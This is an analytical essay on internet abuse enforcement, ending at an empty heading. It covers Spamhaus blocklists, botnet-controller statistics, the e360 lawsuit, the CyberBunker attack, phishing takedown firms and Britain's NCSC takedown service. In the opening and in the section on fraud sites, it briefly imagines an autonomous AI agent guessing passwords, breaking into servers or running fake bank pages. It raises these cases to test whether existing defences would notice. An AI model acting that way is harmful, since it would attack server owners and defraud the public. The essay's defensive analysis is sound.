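Spamhaus puts an IP address on the SBL if spammers or other abusers appear to control or use it, or if someone makes it available to them. It judges messages by whether they are unsolicited and sent in bulk, not by whether they are legal. The SBL also covers security threats, including phishing pages, botnet controllers and password guessing, and its wording is broad enough to include new kinds of threat. An autonomous AI agent that guessed passwords could therefore get its server listed without anyone realising it was an agent.

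DROP requires much stronger evidence. According to Spamhaus' *Don't Route Or Peer Lists (DROP)*, investigators must first show that an IP address range belongs to a criminal group or a "bulletproof" host, which shelters criminals from complaints. Spamhaus says it never lists ranges controlled by a legitimate network.

Only the network or host responsible for an address can request its removal from the SBL, and it has to explain how it solved the problem. If a customer is spamming from a dedicated server, Spamhaus suggests that the host disconnect the machine, delete the customer's domain records and stop accepting mail for the customer. Removal is free, but Spamhaus alone decides whether to grant it.

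An abuse email asks the host to do something once. An SBL entry can keep causing trouble until the host has done it.

### From one address to the whole network

Spamhaus may widen a listing to a host's own infrastructure, a larger range or the entire network if the host ignores notices for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. *Policy in Action* (Stith, 2024), a talk by Spamhaus' industry liaison, describes this as a last resort and says such cases are very few.

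Suppose a host has 4,096 addresses and rents each to one customer for €20 a month. A quarter of the customers send mail from their servers. One customer runs a phishing page, and the host ignores a notice about it.

| What Spamhaus lists | Addresses | Other customers with mail problems | Their monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phishing server | 1 | 0 | €0 |
| The block around it | 256 | About 64 | About €1,280 |
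| The whole network | 4,096 | About 1,020 | About €20,400 |

Removing the phisher would cost the host €20 a month and take up an employee's time, regardless of which listing prompts it. After the first listing, the host has little financial reason to act. The second puts 64 times the phisher's rent at risk, and the third puts a quarter of the host's revenue at risk.

The table probably overstates how many customers would leave, since some would stay and send their mail through another company. But it leaves out the cost of answering customers' complaints, and the cost of a listing that includes the host's own mail server. The host's invoices and replies to customers might then bounce too.

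Widening the listing doesn't always end the abuse. Stith describes a range of 1,024 addresses at KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, where investigators found thousands of scam domains. Spamhaus listed the range, but new scam domains kept appearing on it. Adding each one to the domain list by hand was too slow, so Spamhaus looked for features the domains shared and now lists matching ones automatically. Mail filters could then catch links to the scams, but the sites remained available to anyone who reached them another way.

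### Botnet controllers at clouds and repeat offenders

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025 counted 21,425 botnet controllers. The *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) for January to June 2026 counted 14,952, 30% fewer. The 2026 count is close to the 15,226 in the second half of 2023, so the fall mostly reversed a recent rise.

These totals average about 83 new controllers a day in the first half of 2026, while Spamhaus' *Botnet Controller List (BCL)* gives a maximum of about 50 new entries a day, so the totals include more than the BCL. One reason is probably that the free BCL leaves out controllers on hacked machines, where blocking all traffic could also cut off the owner.

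Spamhaus ranks networks by newly observed controllers, which it treats as a sign of how well they check new customers. It ranks them separately by active controllers, as a sign of how well they respond to reports. Dividing active controllers by new controllers per day gives roughly how long a controller stays online. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, had 1,017 new controllers in 181 days, or 5.6 a day. If its 77 active controllers were the number online on a typical day, they lasted an average of about 14 days. Spamhaus doesn't define "active" precisely, so the estimates in the last column are approximate.

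| Network | New, Jul–Dec 2025 | New, Jan–Jun 2026 | Active, Jul–Dec 2025 | Active, Jan–Jun 2026 | Estimated days online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,428 | 1,017 | 175 | 77 | 23, then 14 |
| Alibaba | 1,502 | 588 | 150 | 71 | 18, then 22 |
| Tencent | 879 | 302 | 97 | 35 | 20, then 21 |
| Amazon | 543 | 335 | 42 | 41 | 14, then 22 |
| Microsoft | 261 | 172 | 27 | 25 | 19, then 26 |
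| Contabo | 346 | 374 | 85 | 14 | 45, then 7 |
| Virtualine | 511 | 382 | 67 | 16 | 24, then 8 |
| Stark Industries | At most 212 | 931 | At most 14 | At most 14 | Under 3 in 2026 |

In the report on late 2025, Spamhaus complained that DigitalOcean and Alibaba were "equipped to do better". Six months later it thanked several large clouds for their progress, though it still called DigitalOcean's problem systemic. Alibaba and Tencent, which it praised, had far fewer new controllers but don't seem to have removed them any faster. Amazon and Microsoft may have become slower at removing them. Contabo, a German host, had slightly more new controllers but apparently removed them much sooner.

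Stark Industries seems to have removed controllers fastest, yet Spamhaus considers it a bulletproof host that Russian-affiliated criminals and hackers run and use. Spamhaus also considers Virtualine a bulletproof host. Such hosts probably look fast because they move customers to new addresses as soon as Spamhaus lists the old ones. Each move adds a "new" controller and makes an old one inactive, so a low count of active controllers can result from evasion as well as from good abuse handling.

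The rankings also contain mistakes. Both reports list Cloudzy, another host that Spamhaus associates with crime, as a new entry. It had 212 new controllers in the first report and 291 in the second, so the second should show a 37% increase.

### Why the count fell

Five large cloud providers (DigitalOcean, Alibaba, Tencent, Amazon and Microsoft) account for about a third of the fall. They may have become better at rejecting criminals who try to sign up, or the criminals may have gone elsewhere. Faster removal can't explain much of it, because Spamhaus counts a controller even if the host removes it the next day.

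Police operations probably explain a smaller part. Rhadamanthys, a target of Operation Endgame in November 2025, had 604 controllers in the second half of that year and at most 65 in the next six months. Controllers for VenomRAT, another target, fell from 185 to 113. These declines make up at least 9% of the total fall. Dutch police also took down CrazyRDP, a bulletproof host, that November.

In *Botnet Spotlight*, an analysis for Spamhaus, Arnold (2026) expected this pressure to move controllers to other hosts rather than reduce their number for long, and suggested Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing as likely destinations. The number of new controllers then fell by 29% at DigitalOcean and 19% at ColoCrossing, and rose by only 8% at Contabo. But Stark Industries gained at least 719, so some criminals may have moved to a host that welcomes them.

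Changes in software may matter more than hosting or policing. Controllers running Cobalt Strike fell from 3,451 to 1,110, a drop equal to 36% of the overall fall, though some of the lost controllers were also at the large clouds. Spamhaus doesn't know whether enforcement or a change of tactics was responsible. Criminals may have switched to Sliver, a free alternative, which gained 1,104 controllers. They may also have changed how their Cobalt Strike servers respond, so that scanners no longer recognise them.

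The domain figures are another reason for caution. In the 20 most abused domain endings, the number of controller domains rose 56%, from 12,011 to 18,742. This suggests that criminals were no less active, and that some had moved behind services that hide a server's address. It doesn't necessarily mean there were more servers, because one server can use many domains.

Other data is mixed. eco (2026), a German internet industry association, reported that malicious links fell from 798,874 in May 2026 to 589,548 in June, and its *topDNS Report* (2026) gives 420,968 for July. This supports a real decline in some kinds of abuse, though links that spread malware are not controllers. The security firm Hunt.io counted 1,252 controllers at Russian hosts in three months, according to VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis* (2026), while Spamhaus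 found only 471 in Russia in six months. Because results differ this much between methods, a 30% change in one organisation's count is weak evidence that hosting has improved.

### Objections to Spamhaus' power

The most obvious objection to a wide listing is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. Spamhaus replies that networks wanting to exchange mail with its users must enforce rules against abuse, and that it widens listings to protect those users. This doesn't help a small business whose neighbour on the network sends spam. The business can't apply for removal itself and depends on the host whose inaction led to the listing. Its practical remedy is to change hosts, and the host's fear of losing customers this way pressures it to act.

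Spamhaus has reduced this harm for hacked websites. Since February 2022, its domain list has been able to block only the hacked hostname instead of the owner's whole domain, according to Miller's *Hostnames coming to Spamhaus Domain Blocklist (DBL) for increased accuracy* (2021).

Critics also object that a private organisation holds this power and that companies can't appeal to anyone outside it. Spamhaus answers that it isn't a law enforcement agency, that courts are often far too slow to stop abuse, and that its users agree with its published policies. A participant in a discussion on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2012) argued that the operators of mail servers, not the blocklists, block mail.

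That is true of each mail server, but a small host can't negotiate with thousands of them, so Spamhaus's decision is effectively final for the host. An outside reviewer for widened listings would be a reasonable safeguard, and it should be affordable if these cases are as rare as Stith says.

Mistakes are harder to assess because Spamhaus describes its false positive rate as extremely low but doesn't give a figure on its list pages. It re-evaluates DROP entries daily and sometimes publishes informational listings, which warn a host without blocking anything. Guidelines by Lewis for the Internet Research Task Force recommend temporary listings and prompt answers to removal requests. For the SBL, Spamhaus makes networks responsible for reporting that a problem is over, so a host that forgets may prolong the listing.

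### The e360 lawsuit

e360 Insight, an American email marketing company, took these complaints to court. In December 2003 Spamhaus had put it on a register of spammers that at least three internet providers had thrown off their networks. e360 said that no provider had ever done so, and sued in 2006 for defamation and lost business. Its statement in BetaNews' *Spamhaus Won't Pay Alleged Spammer* (2006) also accused Spamhaus of extortion and blackmail.

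Spamhaus, then based in Britain, answered the suit but later stopped defending itself. The judge ruled against it by default and awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full amount its owner had claimed. He also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 unless it could prove a violation of American law. Spamhaus refused to comply, arguing that the order had no force in Britain.

On appeal, Judge Ripple (2007), in *E360 Insight v. the Spamhaus Project*, upheld the default judgment but overturned the award and the ban. The lower court had accepted the damages without a proper inquiry, and the ban replaced Spamhaus' own listing criteria with a different test. After a trial on damages, the lower court awarded $27,002. According to Pinsent Masons' *11m spamhaus damages award reduced to 27000*, it found that the listing had ended e360's contracts with three customers and allowed one month's income from them. Judge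 Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, reduced the total to $3 because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit.

Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory and accused e360 of sending millions of spam messages, many through hijacked computers. But the courts never examined whether the original listing was correct, because Spamhaus had lost that question by default. They also never considered its strongest legal defence, Section 230, an American law that protects companies that filter content. CircleID (2010) argued that this law could have applied.

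The case therefore doesn't establish that Spamhaus can list whomever it likes, but it does show that a lawsuit is little help to a company that needs its mail delivered within days. e360 had gone out of business by 2009, two years before the final ruling.

### CyberBunker and the 2013 attack

CyberBunker, a Dutch host in a former NATO bunker, advertised bulletproof hosting. After Spamhaus listed several of its address ranges, a group of hosts and spammers organised an attack in March 2013 that flooded Spamhaus with traffic. Prince (2013), whose company Cloudflare was protecting the Spamhaus website, reported in *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* that the attack began at about 10 gigabits per second. According to Krebs on Security (2016), it eventually exceeded 300 gigabits per second and briefly knocked Cloudflare offline.

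Scientific American's *The Truth behind the "Biggest Cyber Attack in History"* quotes Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who claimed to speak for CyberBunker, objecting that "nobody ever deputized Spamhaus" to decide what belongs on the internet. Police arrested him in Spain that April. He denied taking part in the attack and was still on trial when Krebs on Security wrote about it. A British teenager pleaded guilty to coordinating the attack.

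The group's chat logs, which Krebs on Security published, help explain why its members were so angry. One complained that Spamhaus had listed 1,024 addresses "just for nothing". Another predicted that Spamhaus would next force a host's upstream providers to disconnect it. The logs don't show whether the complaint was justified, but they suggest that listings hurt even hosts with criminal customers.

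The members also planned to attack Spamhaus' name servers, which mail servers needed to look up addresses, and its email, so that hosts that had fixed their problems couldn't get their listings removed. A successful attack would also let more spam through.

### Hosts with no innocent customers to lose

The calculation for the host with 4,096 addresses assumed that most of its customers were honest. A bulletproof host has few such customers, and botnet controllers and scam sites can work without sending any mail. Criminals may even see an SBL listing as confirmation that the host doesn't give in to complaints. DROP is a greater threat because it blocks all traffic, but only on networks that use it.

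Bulletproof hosts can also replace listed addresses. Companies now lease IPv4 ranges through brokers, and criminals change company names and network numbers quickly. Stith describes how Spamhaus investigated RDP.monster, a bulletproof host that let customers sign up anonymously. Its network was registered to a front man in Belgium. Spamhaus listed its addresses and pressured the networks connecting it, until a mistake by the operators revealed that a French company, Stellar Group, was behind it. Stellar then got its own network number and leased 256 addresses from Neterra, a Bulgarian broker. Spamhaus now knew who owned the network, so it could put the new range on DROP as a precaution.

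That investigation succeeded because somebody made a mistake. Arnold says many bulletproof hosts now use a "separation of liabilities", which presumably means dividing the addresses, servers and sales among different companies. Some have shell companies in the Seychelles, but Arnold believes most hosts are physically in Western countries, where police could reach the machines.

Large clouds are protected from this pressure because they have so many honest customers that a mail provider would anger its own users by refusing all traffic from them. Spamhaus can list individual addresses at DigitalOcean, but it can't credibly threaten to block the whole company. Its pressure is therefore probably strongest on small and medium-sized hosts with mostly honest customers.

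The networks that carry a bulletproof host's traffic have more power over it than the companies that refuse its mail. Spamhaus recommends that these networks check DROP before accepting a new customer. But *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You*, by the research firm Interisle, describes Neon Core Network, which was still connected through the carrier aurologic despite many reports of phishing and several active botnet controllers. Interisle couldn't confirm that Neon Core was a bulletproof host. A carrier would face the same uncertainty, and it would lose a paying customer by disconnecting the network.

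## Buying phishing takedowns from brand-protection firms

Many banks and retailers pay a specialist to find fake login pages and get them removed, because customers may enter their passwords before pressure from a blocklist makes the host act. Netcraft and PhishLabs, owned by the software company Fortra, both sell this service, and Netcraft also works for the British government. The industry calls it brand protection because these firms also pursue fake apps, social-media accounts and text messages that use a client's name.

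### From a suspicious page to a dead one

When a criminal registers a domain that resembles a bank's and puts a copy of the login page on it, a brand-protection firm may spot the name among newly registered domains or in the public logs of new encryption certificates. A fake page on a hacked website needs no new domain, so the firm also relies on data from the bank. Netcraft's *Phishing & Scam Protection* lists several sources, including an address for forwarding suspicious emails and the bank's web logs. The logs help because a fake page often sends the victim to the real bank, and the browser may reveal where the visitor came from.

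A domain name that resembles a brand's isn't proof of phishing, so the firm has to inspect the page. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* (2026) describes following the links, entering login details and reading the text inside images. Staff or software then save the evidence and send blocking requests to browser makers and mail-filter providers. At the same time, they send removal requests to the host, the registrar and sometimes the site's owner.

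The blocking often comes late or not at all. The 2025 study *7 Days Later* checked phishing sites every 30 minutes. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in several browsers, detected only 18.4% of them, after an average of 4.5 days.

If nobody answers the removal request, the firm tries again or finds another contact. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* attributes most delays to requests waiting in shared inboxes, and says the company's system escalates stalled cases automatically. Legal routes also exist, but the trademark procedure for domain names takes several weeks.

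Some providers let a firm take pages down without emailing a report first. PhishLabs' *Phishing Site Takedown* advertises "automated killswitches", which connect to a provider's systems and take a page down once PhishLabs has confirmed that it is phishing. This must save time, but it also removes the provider's own check on mistakes.

After a phishing site is removed, the firm keeps checking whether it has come back. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people from takedown firms, targeted companies, service providers and the British police. One takedown firm told them that 10% to 15% of phishing sites reappeared in the same place within a week. Some firms also enter invented login details into the fake page so that the bank can recognise the thief who tries to use them.

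### What the host needs to see

Besides the basics of any abuse report, such as exact times and a screenshot, a report on the fake bank page would ideally contain:

- the page's source code and the address to which it sends the stolen passwords
- any redirects that lead to the page
- the original email or text message, with its technical headers
- the country and type of device from which the page is visible
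- proof that the bank has authorised the firm to act

Rapid7's *Additional Monitoring and Protection Steps* tells the security company's customers that the registrar requires the original phishing message because its headers tie it to the domain. Rapid7's *Evidence Best Practice Guidelines* adds that requests generally succeed more often with a registered trademark and a signed letter of authorisation, but a small charity may have neither.

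Recipients also want to receive the same facts in different ways. Takedown firms told Hutchings and colleagues that one provider wants a ticket, another an encrypted list of links, and a third a phone call in Mandarin. British police forces usually sent their own standard form to every recipient. Clients pay takedown firms in good part for knowing these preferences.

### How contracts reward speed

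Firms compete on how fast they remove pages, so it matters how they measure removal time. Netcraft's guide distinguishes the first outage, when the page becomes unavailable somewhere, from the last, when it is gone everywhere. For example, if a host removes the page after 33 minutes, that is the first outage. If the criminal then restores it on another server and the registrar suspends the domain after 20 hours, that is the last. A contract that pays for the first outage gives the firm little reason to keep working until the last.

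The point from which takedown time is measured can matter even more. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study of attacks on a major financial company, found that the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit, so a takedown 33 minutes after detection would still have left victims exposed for more than nine hours. Netcraft now claims a median of under five minutes from first visit to detection, which would be a large improvement if clients could confirm it.

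Medians also hide the worst cases. A firm could leave four in ten pages online for months without affecting its median, so a buyer should ask for the average and for a list of the pages still online after a week.

The way a firm is paid can give it bad incentives. PhishLabs offers an "unlimited takedown model", presumably for a flat fee, which would mean it earns nothing extra for removing the most stubborn pages. A firm paid per takedown would have a reason to count generously. Hutchings and colleagues found that some organisations counted requests instead of removals, counted a page again when it reappeared, or counted several links to one page separately.

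Faster takedowns limit the losses from each phishing page but may not drive criminals away. *INFERMAL* found that the time malicious domains stayed up had minimal effect on which registrars phishers chose.

### The bank pays and the host does the work

The bank pays the takedown firm, but nobody pays the host for reading the report, checking the page and perhaps dealing with an angry customer. Several people told Hutchings and colleagues that some recipients of takedown requests have little economic reason to respond.

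Most hosts removed phishing pages when somebody asked. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, noted that this happened across borders, usually without police, courts or any law specifying what a notice should contain. Administrators recognised phishing as crime. Earlier, in 2003, complaining about the unauthorised use of a bank's logo, or even its font, often worked better than reporting the phishing itself.

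A few hosts pay for detection themselves. One takedown firm in the interviews had hosting providers as clients and searched their networks for malicious pages. This means the company that can fix the problem pays to find it, but a host that is indifferent to abuse won't buy the service.

Clients generally pay only for takedowns of phishing pages that use their own name. Some pursue only some of these pages because replacements soon appear, and they spend the money saved on detecting stolen passwords. A brand without a contract has to rely on its own staff, volunteers, or hosts that check their own networks.

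### Pages the contracted firm didn't know about

In 2008 takedown firms said they removed phishing pages within hours, but researchers kept measuring average lifetimes of days. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, traced much of this difference to the firms not sharing their lists of phishing pages with each other. They combined six months of data from two takedown firms with other feeds and checked which pages each firm knew about. If firm B found a page imitating a client of firm A, A might never hear of it, and B had no contract to remove it.

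Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, presented the figures for one bank, a client of firm A:

| Who found the page | Pages | Average time online | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only firm A | 361 | 21 hours | 0 hours |
| Firm A first, then others | 48 | 92 hours | 7 hours |
| Others first, then firm A | 744 | 69 hours | 22 hours |
| Only others | 1,215 | 254 hours | 40 hours |

Firm A had missed 51% of the pages it was supposed to remove. (A median of zero means that at least half the pages were already gone when the researchers first looked.)

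Across all of A's banks, Clayton attributed 58% of the total time that fake pages were online to the lack of sharing. For B's banks, the figure was 22%. B's lower figure may reflect its smaller clients rather than better service, because firms missed a larger share of the pages that imitated big banks. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton's Light Blue Touchpaper summary of the research, estimated the extra money at risk for the two firms' clients at $326 million a year. He called the underlying model "rough and ready", so I would trust the time figures more than the dollar estimate.

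One weakness of this comparison is that the pages in other people's feeds may have been unusually durable to begin with, since a page that stays up for weeks gives more people time to find it. But Moore and Clayton's paper on incentives supports the same conclusion. In January 2008, a large online company was aware of 345 of the 588 fake pages that used its two brands. Those pages lasted about four hours on average, while the 243 it didn't know about lasted about 111 hours. The unknown pages were 41% of the total but accounted for 95% of the time online. Durability alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

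Moore and Clayton proposed that the firms share their raw lists of phishing pages. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a takedown company, replied that the best firms would stop investing in detection if they had to give the results to weaker rivals. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore suggested a club whose members would pay each other finder's fees. If firm A found 200 pages that firm B had missed, and B found 100 that A had missed, B would pay A for the difference of 100.

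Readers pointed out that a dishonest firm could create phishing pages to "find" them, though a good auditor might catch this. A commenter from PhishLabs said that takedown firms got much of their data from internet providers whose contracts forbade passing it on. That problem is harder to solve because a finder's fee doesn't change those contracts.

### Whether firms share more now

There are now more places to share phishing links. Members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) report them to its eCrime eXchange, according to the group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). But the exchange alone isn't evidence of progress, because APWG was already giving takedown firms a common feed in 2008.

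Oxford Information Labs, a British research organisation, launched the Global Signal Exchange in January 2025 with Google as co-founder. Members contribute links, domains, phone numbers and other traces of scams, and can search each other's contributions. By July 2026 the exchange had over 1.3 billion data points, according to Cifas (2026), a British fraud-prevention service that joined that month and added almost 500 signals on its first day. SecurityBrief UK reported that Amazon was another new source, and that members would soon receive signals as they arrived, through an interface still in testing.

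The exchange promotes a case that began with 87 email addresses and four web addresses from Britain's National Crime Agency. According to Mobile Europe's *UK's Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers' backing*, these led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and the identification of more than 5,000 fake websites. The figures come from a company statement, and the websites were identified but not necessarily removed. Still, the case illustrates how a large platform can go beyond a feed of single links by searching its own records for accounts connected to the ones it receives.

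Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 37 data-sharing platforms. According to SecurityBrief US, he found that 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential, but most platforms still focused on their own countries.

The 2008 test measured how many pages impersonating a client were unknown to the client's own takedown firm. None of these figures measures that, and no one seems to have repeated the test recently, but a bank could run a small version itself. For a month, it would collect every page in other feeds that used its name, then ask its takedown firm for a dated list of the pages the firm had known about.

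### How much removal these firms account for

Netcraft claims to take down a third of the world's phishing sites. If that is right, and its competitors handle a comparable number, takedown firms could be responsible for most removals. The available figures are hard to compare:

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Netcraft takes down 33% of global phishing sites | Company statement |
| Netcraft's median takedown time is 33 minutes, with a 99.8% success rate | Company statement |
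| Takedown firms made 78% of 1.3 million takedowns | Interviewees' estimates, collected by Hutchings and colleagues |
| Phishing sites last 54 hours on average, with a median of 5.46 hours | Independent measurement, *7 Days Later* |
| Registrars delete phishing domains 11.5 days after detection on average | Independent measurement, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* |

Netcraft doesn't explain on its web page how it counted the world's phishing sites, or how it knows that its notices caused the removals. It also credits the 33 minutes to relationships with "global carriers and U.S. toll-free providers", but these are telephone companies, and relationships with them don't obviously explain the removal of web pages. The guide recommends a much looser target, a first outage within 24 hours at cooperative hosts. Netcraft's median and the independent one could still both be accurate,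 because Netcraft may be counting only the pages it pursued.

The 78% is weaker support than it looks because it depends on who agreed to an interview. Five takedown firms reported about a million removals between them, and Hutchings and colleagues warned against using the numbers to compare types of organisation. One hosting provider said it rarely received requests because it removed most bad sites itself. Interviewing a few more hosts like that could have changed the percentage a lot.

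Like URLhaus's takedown times, independent measurements don't show who caused a removal. *7 Days Later* found that 67% of takedowns appeared as failed domain lookups. Registrars and registries may therefore carry out more removals than hosts do, though a lookup can also fail because criminals abandoned the domain. The 11.5 days in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* measure the removal of domains, which can happen long after the page is gone. Domains that imitated brands lasted 19.9 days, longer than average, perhaps because the brand's contractor stopped pursuing the domain once the host had deleted the page.

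The claim is plausible for pages that imitate paying clients, where Moore and Clayton found large differences between known and unknown pages. Nobody has shown that it holds for phishing as a whole.

### When takedowns go wrong

Some fake pages appear only to chosen victims, such as phone users in the targeted country, and show everyone else a harmless page or an error. According to PhishFort's *Phishing Takedown Process Explained*, a takedown firm that mistakes this for a successful takedown closes the case while the page keeps collecting passwords. Reopening a case for a page that really is down damages the firm's credibility with the host. Netcraft's guide recommends checking through mobile browsers and home internet connections in the targeted country.

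Hacked websites present a different risk, which is that a takedown can put an innocent owner's whole site offline. One takedown firm told Hutchings and colleagues that about 80% of phishing attacks used hacked sites, and that about 20% of hosts removed the entire site instead of the offending pages. If those hosts held 20% of the hacked phishing sites, 16 of every 100 phishing takedowns would have put an innocent owner offline. With Bayer and colleagues' later estimate that 25% of phishing domains were hacked, the figure would be five. Criminals also steal owners' registrar passwords and add subdomains, which makes a legitimate domain look fraudulent and can get it suspended.

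Clients also make mistakes, as when large companies lose track of their own marketing and recruitment sites and ask for their removal. Others mistype a domain or leave out a hyphen. Senders lose almost nothing by making false claims, and providers also received requests aimed at competitors and critics. Some aggressive trademark claims effectively target them too.

Two old experiments with copyright notices suggest that hosts may not catch false ones. Moore and Clayton describe how Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in the 19th century, and complained anonymously that it was still in copyright. The British provider removed it. The American provider asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers wouldn't sign. In a similar Dutch test, seven of ten providers removed a text from 1871. The supposed customers never protested in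 either experiment, so a real site owner who objected might have kept the text online.

Hosts also receive duplicate reports about phishing pages, because a bank, the firm it hired, and its customers may each report the same page. Without shared case records, none of them can tell whether the host is already working on it.

### Fraud that imitates no paying client

Moore and Clayton's paper on incentives compared how long different kinds of site stayed online in 2007 and early 2008:

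| Type of site | Who tried to remove it | Sites | Average time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing that the brand's owner knew about | The brand's owner | 345 | 4 hours |
| Phishing that the owner didn't know about | Unclear | 243 | 111 hours |
| Fake escrow services, which pretend to hold a buyer's payment safely | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours |
| Recruitment of people to launder stolen money | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 hours |
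| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 hours |
| Illegal online pharmacies | Almost nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours |

How quickly material is removed has little to do with how serious the crime is. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed up for a month on average. Britain's hotline passed reports about foreign sites to a partner or the authorities in the country concerned, while takedown firms wrote directly to whoever could remove the page.

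Technical difficulty doesn't explain the order either. The pharmacies used networks of hacked machines that constantly changed their addresses, but phishing domains on the same type of network lasted only 96 hours.

One money-laundering gang's sites used the name of a real firm, Draper Investment, and all seven domains went down together after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the firm had complained. The gang then reused the design under an invented name, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours. Banks lost money through both, but neither they nor their takedown firms pursued money-laundering sites, because the pages didn't carry a bank's name.

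These figures are 18 years old, and volunteers and platforms may now be quicker, but the incentive hasn't changed. If an autonomous AI agent broke into servers without imitating anyone, no takedown firm would gain a client. If it also ran fake bank pages, the bank's contractor would have the pages removed but might never look for the server running the agent.

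## Running takedowns as a government service

A government can hire a takedown firm as a bank does, but it can also pay for removals that no private client would order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, does both. It pays Netcraft to pursue fake government sites anywhere in the world, and malicious sites hosted in Britain regardless of which brand they imitate.

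### Why Britain began

The NCSC's Takedown Service started in June 2016 and joined the larger Active Cyber Defence programme that November. Ciaran Martin, who then ran the NCSC, thought that most attacks were fairly simple but that too many still succeeded. He thought government had a role in taking the lead, "at least temporarily", according to Defense Daily's *New British Cyber Chief Outlines New Active Cyber Defense Plans*.

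Companies had complained that officials demanded security measures without understanding the commercial consequences. In *Active Cyber Defence*, Levy (2016) promised that the government would test each measure on itself and publish the results before asking anyone else to adopt it.

### What the service removes

Levy described three targets: phishing hosted in Britain, malicious code injected into British websites, and phishing anywhere that imitated the British government. Departments don't have to sign up.

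The list has grown since then. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2020 describes adding fake online shops and investment scams with invented celebrity endorsements. A fake shop qualifies if it is hosted in Britain or takes payment in sterling. The National Crime Agency then funded action against servers that send extortion emails and against more web shells, the control panels that intruders leave on hacked servers. In August 2022 the service added honeypots, which led to almost 41,000 takedowns for password guessing by the end of the year.

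The NCSC also drops work that others take on. It stopped pursuing fake technical-support pages when it found that Microsoft, the brand they imitated most, was already acting against them. The Financial Conduct Authority took over the removal of fake investment firms in May 2021 by buying its own service.

Netcraft searches spam for known patterns and watches domains with deceptive names. In 2019 it found about 8,700 of these domains and monitored their holding pages until harmful content appeared, which happened on 99. If the attacker seems to have registered the domain, Netcraft contacts only the host or registrar, because a message to the site's owner would probably reach the attacker.

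Some cases need the owner's help. In 2021 Netcraft found web shells on 2,920 British mail servers after criminals exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange. Netcraft emailed the owners at standard addresses, and the NCSC used the same data to alert subscribers of its Early Warning service.

### Reports from the public

Since April 2020, anyone in Britain has been able to forward a suspicious email to the NCSC's Suspicious Email Reporting Service. Mobile customers can forward scam texts to 7726. Netcraft checks the links from both sources and tries to remove the malicious ones.

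Public reports help find fake pages that the imitated company's own takedown contractor has missed. Moore and Clayton measured this problem in 2008. In 2020 the NCSC noticed that fakes of certain brands were staying online, and concluded that these brands either had no takedown firm or had one that didn't know about the pages. In the last two months of that year, it took down 4,452 campaigns that the public had reported. PayPal and the delivery company DPD were among the main brands imitated. Since 2021 the NCSC has also been able to share the reported links with other takedown firms it has vetted.

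Removals have grown more slowly than reports. By the 2022 annual review, the service had received 13.7 million reports and removed 174,000 scam links, according to NCSC (2022). By June 2026 it had received 55.7 million reports and removed 443,000 malicious websites, according to Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026). If both sources count removals the same way, the service removed one address for every 79 reports in the first period and one for every 156 since. A likely explanation, given in NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2022, is that Netcraft had already found most of the malicious content and more people were reporting the same attacks.

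### Results by year

In its first year or so, the service removed 121,479 phishing sites hosted in Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC’s ‘Active Cyber Defence’ Initiative Boasts Impressive First-Year Results*. The average time to remove a fake government site fell from 42 hours to 10, according to Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks*. The NCSC's own reports give these later results, in which a campaign can include many links:

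| Year | Campaigns removed, all types | Median hours online, fake government phishing | Phishing links hosted in Britain | Median hours online, phishing hosted in Britain | Britain's share of global phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51,569 | 13 | – | 9 | About 2% |
| 2019 | 45,603 | 15 | 155,319 | 12 | About 2% |
| 2020 | 700,595 | 21 | 122,109 | 14.5 | 1.3% in August |
| 2021 | 2.7 million | 14 | 113,457 | 10 | About 2% |
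| 2022 | 1.8 million | – | 77,471 | 7 | 1.7% in December |

The first column mostly reflects what the NCSC chose to count. Servers that sent extortion emails made up 69% of the total in 2021 and 74% in 2022, while there were only about 55,000 phishing campaigns in each of those years.

The mail-server figures may not describe takedowns in the usual sense. Many of the servers were on the networks of telephone companies such as Bharti Airtel and Vodafone. From 2019 on, almost every type of malicious mail server had a median time online of 24 to 26 hours, although response times for other attacks varied widely. The NCSC may therefore be closing a case when a server has sent nothing for a day. If so, the total includes machines that changed address or stopped sending without any intervention.

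Recent totals need the same caution. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports that the NCSC's 2025 annual review credits the service with removing 1.2 million phishing campaigns. That would be about 20 times the 2022 figure for phishing, so the total probably includes other attacks. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) also gives 1.2 million for the past year but calls them takedowns. It reports that more than half of phishing links disappeared within an hour.

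### What the programme can claim

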